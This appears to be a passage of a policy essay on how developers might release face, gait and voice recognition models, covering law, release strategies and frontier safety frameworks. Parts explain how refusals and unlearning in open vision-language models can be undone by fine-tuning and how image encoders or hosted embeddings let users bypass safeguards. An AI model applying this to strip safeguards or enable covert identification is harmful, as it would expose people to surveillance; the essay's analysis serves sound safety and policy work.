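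Under Recital 103, part of the Act's explanatory text, the exceptions don't cover components that their makers sell or otherwise monetise, for example through paid support. Kazeeva criticises the Act for not defining open-source AI systems precisely, but its recitals describe licences that let people freely use, change and redistribute the work. A non-commercial licence like the one on InsightFace's weights therefore probably doesn't qualify. A developer that forbids surveillance in its licence may lose an exemption for the same reason.

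A written warning can also have legal effect under Article 25(2). Someone who turns a supplied AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must cooperate and share documentation unless it clearly specified that nobody should make that change. Amos's sentence about privacy had no legal force, but from December 2027 a more exact sentence in a README could exempt a developer from this duty, though it would not protect anyone the changed system identifies.

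### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can order developers to destroy a model. The best-known case is Everalbum, a photo-storage company accused of misleading its customers about face recognition. According to the FTC (2021), the US consumer regulator, the company switched the feature on for everyone outside three US states and the EU, gave those users no way to turn it off, and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts.

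The settlement required Everalbum to delete those former users' photographs, the face embeddings, and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, as saying the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The FTC had let earlier offenders keep such algorithms. According to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, Everalbum must also get consent before it uses biometric data to develop models. European regulators can also order a model erased if a lesser measure, such as retraining, would not be enough.

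The deletion order worked because Everalbum held the models. Such an order binds only the company it names, so if Everalbum had published its weights, copies that other people had downloaded would have kept working. Article 19 of the GDPR has a similar limit. It requires a developer that erases personal data to tell everyone who received it, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer who kept a list of approved recipients could write to them, but one who posted a public link usually doesn't know who they are.

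Developers who are unsure about their training data should resolve the doubt before publishing, because a regulator can still punish them afterwards but cannot undo the release.

### Export controls on published software

Governments restrict exports of some surveillance equipment. Sending software abroad electronically can count as an export, and the sender must then comply with these rules. The US Export Administration Regulations exclude most software that its owner has published without restrictions on further distribution, including by posting it on a public website. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a control on face recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but the exclusion would still cover most freely published software. A US control on the weights of very large AI models, issued in January 2025 and withdrawn that May, also left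 out openly published models.

Gated release is more careful than open release, but US export rules burden it more, because weights that go only to approved applicants do not count as published. The developer therefore has to check who the applicants are. Since 2019 the US has required a licence for exports to Megvii, the company behind Face++, and to several other Chinese surveillance firms. An American laboratory that emailed its encoder to Megvii would need that licence, while one that posted the same file for everyone probably would not.

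EU law is less certain. Its dual-use regulation, which covers goods with civilian and military uses, exempts software in the public domain from its control list. But Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance tools if the exporter knows the buyer intends to use them for repression or serious human rights violations, and the exemption is not written to cover that rule. Commission guidance from 2024 suggests that some face recognition software could count as such a tool. Someone who posts a file for anyone to download seldom knows a buyer's plans, but a developer who helps a foreign police force install the software might.

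### What falls on someone who only publishes weights

The table separates the duties of a developer who publishes bare weights from those of someone who uses them to build a search system.

| Rule | Publisher of the weights | Builder or operator of a search system |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Lawful training data; evidence that the weights do not reveal the people in it | A legal basis and an Article 9 exception for probes and gallery entries |
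| BIPA | Written releases from Illinois residents whose faces or voices it used in training | Written releases from Illinois residents in the gallery |
| AI Act bans | None, unless the release includes a scraping tool | No untargeted scraping of faces; police limits on live identification |
| AI Act high-risk duties, from December 2027 | None for bare weights under an open licence | Provider or deployer duties |
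| FTC orders | Deletion of the developer's own copies | Deletion of its models and galleries |
| Export controls | Usually none in the US for a public download; less certain in the EU | Licences for restricted buyers |

A developer with lawful training data and well-tested weights can therefore publish the first free encoder that recognises masked faces or distant walkers. Under the GDPR and BIPA, the developer has duties only to the people in its training data. Strangers identified with the encoder must rely on rules that bind the recipient, who may be hard to find. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity. The man with 500 profile pictures might claim that exemption, although stalking laws could still apply to him.

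The EU's ban on scraping faces has no test for foreseeable misuse, so a developer who can foresee that stalkers will download its encoder may still publish it. Legislators could have gone further, as they did in the July 2026 amendment, which bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. That ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers providers whose systems foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The recitals also mention open-source release as a factor in deciding what a provider must do once it learns of misuse.

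## Choosing a form of release

A developer with lawful training data and an estimate of what the model adds still has to decide whether to keep the model private, post the weights for anyone to download, or choose something in between. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes large language models. The framework is about general-purpose models, but a developer cannot close an open face encoder either, so one who is unsure has a reason to start with a more closed form.

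### Keeping the model private

A developer who publishes nothing keeps this model away from stalkers, shopkeepers and governments, but also from honest users and outsiders who could check its errors. Withholding works only until somebody else publishes an equivalent. Joseph Redmon, who created the free object detector YOLO, announced in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and threat to privacy. Two months later, other programmers published a stronger version, YOLOv4.

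Google has refused to sell general face recognition since 13 December 2018, when it announced that its cloud business would not offer the technology "before working through important technology and policy questions". Microsoft and Amazon already sold such services at the time. Google's customers can locate faces in a picture, but according to Google Cloud's *Detect faces*, they still cannot use the service to recognise specific individuals.

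Google made one exception in 2019, a service that names celebrities in videos and photographs. According to Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition*, the service is limited to media companies and approved partners, who must apply and may use it only on professionally produced material. Google commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR to guide the design. Google holds the gallery, which covers thousands of people, and celebrities can opt out. Customers receive neither the encoder nor the gallery. VentureBeat reported that they cannot add anyone to the gallery, even for private use, so they can't upload the profile pictures of 500 students.

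Google's refusal kept its own encoder out of police searches, but police could still use others. Within a few days in June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft barred American police from using theirs. But the number of police searches on Clearview kept growing.

### A hosted service for vetted customers

A developer that hosts the model can choose its customers, log their searches and close their accounts. Microsoft let almost anyone use its face service until 21 June 2022, when it began requiring customers to register and get approval (*Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*, 2022). Existing customers had a year to apply. The rule covers verification as well as identification, but anyone may still use the tool that only detects faces.

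Under the policy, Microsoft accepts only customers who work directly with its account teams. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2022), permitted uses include checking the identity of someone who opens an account and letting people through a door without a card. Microsoft applied the same restriction to speaker recognition and to the more advanced version of its voice-cloning product. The man with 500 profile pictures does not work with a Microsoft account team, so the policy excludes him.

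Requiring approval also shuts out people with good reasons to use the service. Buolamwini and Gebru could audit Microsoft's product in 2018 because anyone could buy access to it. A researcher who wanted to repeat their audit on the identification feature would now need Microsoft's permission.

Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* still described the restriction in May 2026. Microsoft still requires each new customer to agree that the service will not be used by or for an American police department. But a host can also loosen its rules. Microsoft's terms for its hosted OpenAI models once prohibited every user from identifying people by their faces. In May 2024 Microsoft replaced that clause with narrower bans, including one on use by American police, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

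Hosting protects the weights only if the service reveals little about them. If it returns embeddings, a customer can submit a few million public photographs and train a new encoder to reproduce those embeddings. A service that returns only match decisions and limits each customer's comparisons gives a copier much less information.

### Products that only verify

Many people need only verification, for example to unlock a phone or log in to a bank. But software that compares two photographs can also identify someone by comparing their photograph with every entry in a gallery. A ban on identification therefore works only if someone controls how many comparisons users can make and which pictures they compare.

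Microsoft's Face Check compares a live selfie with the photograph on the person's digital credential. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Face Check Identity Verification for Enterprise Use* (2024) reports that the service shares only the result of the match, tries to detect deepfakes and costs $0.25 a check. Because it requires a live selfie, it is nearly useless for identifying a stranger. Even without that requirement, comparing one face with 500 classmates would cost $125 at that price, and comparing it with ten million people would cost $2.5 million.

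A verification-only product can't sort a family's photographs or tell a blind person which friend has walked in, because both tasks are searches. The restriction also lasts only while the developer keeps the encoder's weights private, since anyone who has them can write a loop that turns them into a search tool.

### Weights for approved applicants

Gated release lets bias auditors and people who design disguises work with the encoder itself. It excludes anyone who cannot show a reason for access, and the developer has to pay staff to read applications. A Microsoft contractor working on a commercial project obtained IBM's face dataset through a questionnaire, which shows how little a form achieves without checks.

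The larger danger is that one recipient shares the weights with others. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice for a program that downloaded them, but copies were already spreading. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

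The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients has the same independent chance p of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients, 40% with 50 and 87% with 200. Face encoders are also easier to pass on than language models because they are smaller. Deng and colleagues' network, for example, takes up 250 megabytes and fits on a phone. A developer could trace a leak by marking each recipient's copy with slight differences in the weights. Tse and colleagues report that people can remove such marks with some effort, though the marks make anonymous misuse harder.

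Gated release therefore suits a short list of known laboratories. A developer who shares the weights with several hundred recipients should expect them to become public and judge the release as if it were open.

### Staged release

OpenAI made staged release well known with the language model GPT-2. On 14 February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

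In August 2019, before OpenAI released its full model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The delay gave OpenAI and its partners nine months to study how well people and software could detect generated text, but OpenAI controlled the timing for only about six of them.

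Z.AI staged the release of its language model GLM-5.3 over a much shorter period. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, against 24.4 for its predecessor, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.AI published the weights on 28 August. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access followed, and the weights were released only after Z.AI's safety evaluations.

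The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that Z.AI spent an extra two weeks on safety evaluation of GLM-5.3. The licence allows commercial use and requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, so it does not stop a small criminal group. The model's size is a bigger obstacle, because running it takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, but a face encoder needs far less.

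Giving partners a model two weeks before its public release can be useful if the model finds software flaws, since they can repair some of them before attackers have it. Early access to a face recognition model is less useful because people cannot change their faces. Websites could move staff portraits behind a login, but one new encoder would not prompt most of them to do so.

Harm from face search also appears slowly. Clearview began in 2017, and the public learned about it in 2020. A review a few months after a limited release would probably find no harm, even if the model was dangerous. Staging only postpones an open release unless the developer decides beforehand what evidence would stop the next step, such as an auditor finding that the encoder works on masked faces when freely available encoders do not.

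### A weaker model, or only the code

Some developers publish a weak version of a model and withhold the stronger one. InsightFace did this with its face-swapping model, which uses an embedding of one person's face to put that face onto someone else's picture. The free version, inswapper_128, produces faces only 128 pixels square. InsightFace offers stronger versions through its online service.

Programmers soon got around the low resolution by passing the blurry output through a separate free network that sharpens faces. They built popular tools this way, including Deep-Live-Cam, which swaps faces in live video and became one of the most popular projects on GitHub in August 2024. Other users have posted copies of inswapper_128 on Hugging Face, where InsightFace doesn't control them.

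Recipients can also train a weak recognition model further. A developer might train an encoder only on clear portraits so that it fails on masked faces, but a recipient can add digital masks to a set of labelled photographs and continue the training, much as Clearview's engineers did. The recipient still needs data and has to do the extra work. Releasing a weak model therefore protects best for gait, because few people outside research groups and camera operators have labelled footage of people walking.

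Publishing code without weights leaves recipients to train the model themselves. Other researchers can check the method but can't test the developer's model, and people who want a ready-made tool get nothing. By 2018, three years after Google published its FaceNet method, the programmer David Sandberg had released his own version with weights trained on a public collection of about 3.3 million photographs. It matched Google's score on the Labeled Faces in the Wild benchmark. Replicating a model could take much longer for a task with no public dataset of similar quality, such as recognising faces from a drone.

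### Licences that forbid misuse

Under a restrictive licence, anyone can still download the weights, and the developer relies on courts to stop forbidden uses. The licence costs the developer almost nothing, though the developer may lose the EU's exemption for open-source components. InsightFace allows only non-commercial research with its free weights, which gives companies a reason to buy the paid ones.

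Courts have enforced free software licences. Robert Jacobsen, who wrote model railway control software, sued a company that had copied his files without the credits his licence required. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeal court ruled that breaking such conditions can infringe copyright, and the company later paid him $100,000 to settle. Jacobsen was suing a known competitor whose product contained the copied files, but the owner of a face encoder would first have to find out that someone was running it on a private computer. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers model weights.

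Meta's licence for Llama forbids military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot from a Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to take the weights back. No court is publicly known to have enforced a clause against surveillance in a model's licence.

Licence restrictions can also be lost when people share modified copies of a model. Tse and colleagues cite research from 2026 finding that the pages for these copies do not reliably carry over the limits on use, so someone who downloads one may never see the original terms. A licence is therefore useful against companies that have lawyers and reputations, but developers should not count on it for protection against individuals or foreign governments.

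### What happened to withdrawn face datasets

Withdrawn datasets show how long copies last after a developer changes its mind. Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 with about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, including journalists and critics of surveillance as well as film stars. After the artist Adam Harvey and the Financial Times drew attention to it, Microsoft took it offline in spring 2019. At about the same time, Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, campus camera footage that researchers used to follow people from one camera to another.

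For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite these two datasets or Labeled Faces in the Wild. They found that researchers had continued to use the withdrawn datasets, often through derived versions. In 2021, for example, Boutros and colleagues trained the larger version of their image-quality model on Deng and colleagues' cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M. Babnik and colleagues still used data derived from MS-Celeb-1M in 2026.

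These researchers work at known institutions, publish under their own names and answer to ethics committees. If seven years and public criticism did not end their use of the data, a developer can't expect anonymous users to delete an encoder. Withdrawal still removes the official source and makes reviewers ask questions, but it works only on people who care what reviewers think.

### Unrestricted weights

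Publishing weights under a permissive licence does not prevent misuse, and the developer gives up control over later uses. In exchange, people can use the model for years without depending on a company. Anyone can still use OpenFace, eleven years after its release. If an encoder is no better than existing open models under any condition that matters to a misuser, restricting it would burden honest users and protect hardly anyone.

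### Why a face encoder cannot refuse

Developers can't train a face encoder to decline to identify strangers the way they train chatbots to decline harmful requests, because an encoder receives only a picture, not a request. It converts the picture into numbers that identify the person. The same kind of output lets a phone recognise its owner and a stalker recognise a woman on a train.

Training the encoder to return the same meaningless vector for everyone who has not consented would not work, because a face doesn't show whether the person has consented. The developer could store a list of approved people in the weights, but the encoder would then fail for the next person who bought a phone, because it could not distinguish a new owner from a stranger on a train.

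A recipient who has the weights can bypass any limits in the software around the encoder, such as a maximum gallery size or a check that a live person is in front of the camera, by calling the encoder directly. Publishing a network that recognises only ten named employees does not help either, because a recipient can discard its last layer and use the rest as an encoder. The same is true of voice and gait models.

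### Vision-language models that decline to name people

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in words, so it can reply that it does not identify people. Some can recognise famous people because their training data included photographs captioned with names.

CLIP, which OpenAI published in January 2021, scores how well a picture fits a piece of text. Alec Radford and colleagues tested whether it could name celebrities without training for the task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that it chose the right name 59.2% of the time from 100 candidates and 43.3% from 1,000, where guessing would give 1% and 0.1%. The paper notes that commercial celebrity recognition did better.

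CLIP's model card, the document that describes its intended uses, rules out surveillance and face recognition however well the model performs. But OpenAI published the code and weights under the MIT licence, which has no such limit. It released the model in stages, adding larger versions until April 2022, and people can now download all of them.

OpenAI kept GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 to accept images, on its own servers. Its September 2023 system card reports that, after training, the model refused more than 98% of test requests to identify celebrities, politicians and private people, and that its accuracy at naming people fell to 0%. The refusals made the model less useful to people like Jonathan Mosen, the blind man whose app stopped describing faces.

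In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) compared refusals across more than 50 models. They invented 40 people and gave each a face, documents and other records, so that no real person was at risk. In some tasks, the model had to say whether two pictures showed the same person, or which of several supplied names belonged to a face. Others required several steps, such as working out a patient's address from a medical report and a vehicle licence. The table gives results for the reasoning tasks, in which a model has to link separate pieces of information to one person. A refusal counts as a wrong answer in the third column and is excluded from the fourth.

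| Model | Weights | Correct, all questions | Correct, when it answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Open | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Llama 4 | Open | 84% | 85% | 0% |
| QvQ-72B | Open | 63% | 70% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hosted | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Hosted | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | Hosted | 46% | 91% | 45% |

The open models mostly refused far less often than OpenAI's, but openness does not explain the whole difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted model, refused less often than the open QvQ-72B. Claude Sonnet 4, also hosted, answered about 81% of all questions correctly, so it cannot have refused many. GPT-5's refusal rate also varied with reasoning effort and language. It refused about 30% of the questions at low effort and 68% at high effort. At medium effort, it refused 43% in English and 56% in Chinese.

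These tests supplied the names, so they measure whether a model matches a face to the right record, not whether it can name a stranger from memory. Matching is still dangerous, because a stalker with a folder of classmates' profiles can also supply the names.

GPT-5's low score came from refusals, since it was right 91% of the time when it answered. Refusal is a working safeguard in a hosted model but would be a weak one in an open model, because a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, as Tse and colleagues report. If someone then shares the altered model, others can use it without repeating the training. A developer planning to publish a vision-language model should therefore test it with the refusals trained away and base the release decision on the result.

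Anyone with the weights of a vision-language model can also skip its text output and use only its image encoder, the network that turns pictures into numbers. Several versions of LLaVA, an open model in the benchmark, use CLIP as their image encoder. CLIP's numbers are less reliable for identifying people than a face encoder's, but they may be good enough to tell people apart in a folder of 50.

### Blurring faces and unlearning identities

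If refusals do not last, a developer of a general model can try to keep it from learning faces. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues found 562,626 faces in ImageNet, a standard collection of images for training networks to recognise objects. Faces appeared in 17% of the images. After the researchers blurred the faces and retrained a range of networks, accuracy at recognising objects fell by at most one percentage point.

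Blurring does little harm to models that don't need faces, but in large datasets it misses many of them. DataComp, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, blurs faces automatically when people download it. Rachel Hong and colleagues checked a small sample in 2025 and estimated that the software had missed about 102 million faces across the collection. Names also remain in the captions unless the developer removes them. Removing them would make it harder for the model to identify people in famous photographs, which might be a drawback for a museum or newspaper archive.

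Keeping material out of training has a more lasting effect than trying to remove what a model learned from it. Tse and colleagues report that language models trained on filtered text resist later attempts to teach them dangerous skills far better than models modified after training, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks. Filtering may protect less well against face recognition, because a recipient can teach a model to recognise faces with ordinary labelled photographs. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained on blurred images adapted to other tasks, including labelling facial features, as well as ordinary networks did. This suggests that developers can blur faces without making a model less adaptable, but also that blurring does not stop someone from training the model on faces later.

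Developers can use unlearning to try to remove a person from a model that has already trained on their pictures. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024), Yingzi Ma and colleagues taught a model invented facts about computer-generated faces and then tried four ways to make it forget them. Every method either left much of the information behind or damaged the model's other abilities. Tse and colleagues cite work on language models which found that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples could bring back knowledge that unlearning appeared to have removed. Even perfect unlearning would fail if the user supplied the missing facts with the question, as the MultiPriv tests did with names.

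Unlearning is even less useful for a face encoder. Deng and colleagues' encoder found people it had never seen almost as reliably as people in its training data. If a developer erased every trace of one person, searches for them would succeed only about four percentage points less often. Removing someone's pictures respects a request about their data, but it does not make them hard to find.

### Matching the release to the model

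The table matches the results of the earlier checks to a form of release. If more than one row applies to a model, the developer should choose the most closed form and reconsider later. "Free encoders" are those anyone can download today, tested with the same preprocessing and with strangers in the gallery.

| What the checks found | Form of release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The training photographs or recordings lack a clear legal basis | No weights, embeddings or images until the developer has settled the question | A deletion order does not reach copies that other people hold |
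| The model is no better than free encoders, even on masked, blurred or distant faces | Open weights, without the final training layer | Misusers gain almost nothing; photo albums and home-made tools benefit |
| Slightly better than today's free encoders, but far better than those of five years ago | Gated weights for a short list of researchers; a dated review before any wider release | Small releases add up |
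| The first to work reliably on masked, blurred or distant faces | A hosted service for vetted customers that returns decisions only; gated weights for a few auditors and designers of disguises | An open release would give the ability permanently to people whom vendors refuse |
| A gait encoder that copes with changed clothes and unfamiliar cameras | No weights, or gated weights for a few laboratories | Camera operators already have the footage |
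| A speaker encoder much better than free ones on telephone calls | A verification product or a hosted service | A short list of suspects is enough to expose a source, and the encoder can help to clone voices |
| The main benefit is checking people who take part willingly | A verification-only product | Users do not need the weights |
| A vision-language model that can link faces to names | Open weights only if the model does little better than free ones with its refusals trained away; blurred faces and filtered names in the training data | Refusals do not survive fine-tuning |

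## Whether frontier safety frameworks cover this harm

Developers of face or gait encoders have no agreed rules for deciding how to release them. The largest AI companies have published rules, known as frontier safety frameworks, for similar decisions about their own models. These frameworks mostly address catastrophes such as a biological attack, and none of the main ones compared below has a threshold for identifying people without their consent. Some of their methods would still help developers of recognition models.

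### Thresholds, safeguards and halts

A frontier safety framework lists a few dangerous things a model might be able to do and describes the level of capability at which each would become a serious risk. The company tests new models against those levels and commits to adding safeguards, or to stopping work, if a model reaches one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls these rules if-then commitments. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared 12 policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development in eight of them.

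OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each area. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

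OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra was the first to reach that Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring would add about 20% in computing overhead. Thresholds can therefore lead a company to accept extra computing overhead.

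Frontier safety frameworks now have some legal weight. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million per violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI models must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

### Which dangers the frameworks list

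The table shows the areas in which four companies and the EU code require special attention. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation means using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

| Document | Version | Areas covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI that improves itself |
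| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned models |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.2, 2025 | CBRN; automated AI research; cyber operations, under assessment |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | 1.1, 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | July 2025 | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control over AI |

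The Anthropic and Meta rows give the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared in February 2026. Anthropic revised its policy that month, and Meta has since published a second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, April 2026) found that nearly all published frameworks still set thresholds for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

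OpenAI's rules are also changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document to show how its practices match EU and Californian law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices. By August it was rewriting that framework. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company and preventing misuse after release.

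The EU code comes closest to covering surveillance. Besides the four areas in the table, it requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and treats risks as more serious if they are hard to reverse. A company could therefore conclude that its vision-language model creates a systemic risk of surveillance. However, these duties apply only to the most capable general-purpose models, so they do not cover face or gait encoders.

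Some companies include harms other than catastrophes in their frameworks. The chip maker Nvidia lists unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, lists child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outcomes. A company that lists a more ordinary harm will not necessarily be strict about it, since Cohere's framework had the lowest score of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

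### What the International AI Safety Report found

Bengio and colleagues write that frameworks tend to focus on a subset of risks, so unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent "receive less emphasis". Their comparison of 12 companies' frameworks supports this, because surveillance is not among the risks it lists. The 2025 edition of their report covered privacy, but the 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves broader concerns to other assessments.

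The report cites two studies on surveillance, and neither examines safety frameworks. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, and 64 were using face recognition. More than half of the advanced democracies in his index used AI surveillance. Feldstein counted lawful and unlawful uses together, so his figures measure how far the technology had spread but not how often governments abused it.

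In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* (2024), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues sorted 321 documented AI privacy incidents into 12 kinds of risk. AI made some of these risks worse, including surveillance and identification, and created others, such as fake pornography of real people. Reported incidents leave out cases that nobody noticed, so they can't be used to measure how common each risk is. Together the studies establish that AI surveillance is widespread and has caused recorded harm, so its absence from the frameworks matters.

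### Why recognition models fail OpenAI's entry test

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The table applies them to another ordinary face encoder and to a gait encoder that still works when people change clothes and the cameras are unfamiliar.

| Criterion | Ordinary face encoder | New gait encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: a clear route to severe harm | Clear route to harm, but doubtful for severe harm | The same |
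| Measurable: tests can track the danger | Yes | Yes |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No, on most ways of counting | No, on most ways of counting |
| Net new: not possible with the tools of 2021 | No | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Largely irremediable | Largely irremediable |

The main obstacle to covering this harm is the severity threshold, and whether the harm meets it depends on how a company values lost privacy in dollars. If everyone in Clearview's 2023 gallery of 30 billion images had as many pictures there as Kashmir Hill, the gallery would cover about 190 million people. At $1,000 each, the amount Illinois law sets for a negligent violation, the harm would total about $190 billion, close to OpenAI's threshold.

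That figure is a poor measure of the damage, because legislators set statutory sums partly to deter companies. Any one encoder would also be responsible for only part of the total. But a company that counts only deaths and economic losses will nearly always put surveillance below the threshold, because most of the harm is neither, such as a woman losing her anonymity on a train or a protester deciding to stay at home.

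The fifth criterion, that nobody can feasibly remedy the danger once it occurs, fits this harm much better. Clearview's unpaid fines and growing gallery show how hard a remedy can be. But OpenAI requires a danger to meet all five criteria, so a harm that is hard to undo is still excluded if each instance is small.

### A gait model under the open-weight framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* addresses irreversible releases more directly than the companies' frameworks do. Suppose a university laboratory wants to apply it to a new gait encoder. On streets and cameras that were not in its training data, the encoder ranks the right person first in 80% of searches, whatever people are wearing. The DPAGait encoder ranked the right person first in 26% to 47% of searches when its developers tested it on an unfamiliar dataset.

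The gait encoder falls outside the scope of Tse and colleagues' framework, which covers only general-purpose models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier. The encoder performs one task, so the laboratory could post its weights without breaking any of the framework's rules. The scope is limited to avoid burdening the many developers of harmless open models.

Other official work has set its scope by model size. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Deng and colleagues' face encoder takes up 250 megabytes, or about 62 million parameters at four bytes each. A model with 10 billion parameters is about 160 times larger, but the encoder can identify people far more reliably than most language models can.

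Tse and colleagues' framework would apply to a general-purpose model that also recognised people by their walk, but its red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, don't cover surveillance. The red lines come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab and concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. No test result for recognising people would therefore move the model towards the red zone, where developers suspend release.

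Tse and colleagues also leave systemic risks off their list because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse than closed release does. For recognition models, there is some evidence that it does, such as the student project Faces of the Riot, which needed no supplier's approval.

### The four dimensions, applied anyway

Tse and colleagues decide how cautious a developer should be by weighing where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it makes possible, and how well society can cope. A developer can apply all four factors to the gait encoder, but some need changes.

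The **deployment environment** factor applies here with one addition. The same encoder poses a modest risk in a hospital that uses it to study stroke recovery and a serious one in a city where police monitor protests. Tse and colleagues already consider the setting, the law and the available oversight. For gait, the laboratory should also ask what footage operators have kept, because a transport authority with two years of stored video could search all of it on the day it downloads the weights.

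**Threat source** needs a larger change. Tse and colleagues rank users by skill and resources, from ordinary people who run existing software to organisations with as much money and computing power as the developer. For gait recognition, access to footage matters more than either. A shopping centre with 300 cameras and one competent engineer could do more harm than a team of machine learning experts with no cameras. The centre's operators may also be acting legally and believe they are preventing theft, so a search for malicious users would miss them.

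Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. He designed them for weapons and cyberattacks, but they also help describe users of recognition models. Infrastructure can include a camera network, and an operator that adds to its gallery every day has a long time horizon. For these models, the list also needs a seventh attribute, the number of identifiable people whose samples the user already holds.

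**Enabling capability** fits this harm best. Tse and colleagues tell developers to judge open models by what a skilled user could make them do with further training. For example, DPAGait, a gait encoder, was three times as accurate in a supermarket when its developers had trained it on footage from that supermarket. A laboratory that tests only on cameras the model was not trained on would therefore underestimate what a camera operator could do after a few weeks of training on local footage.

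Language model developers compare a model with its safeguards on and off. This comparison is unnecessary for a gait encoder, which has no refusals to remove. Anyone who receives the model can immediately use every capability the laboratory measures.

Societal resilience needs the most work. Tse and colleagues cite public education about misinformation, stronger computer security and checks on orders for synthetic DNA as examples. They also expect open models to help defenders. People filmed by a camera have few comparable defences. Resilience against gait recognition depends mainly on limiting how long operators may keep footage and on having regulators who can inspect a system and have it switched off.

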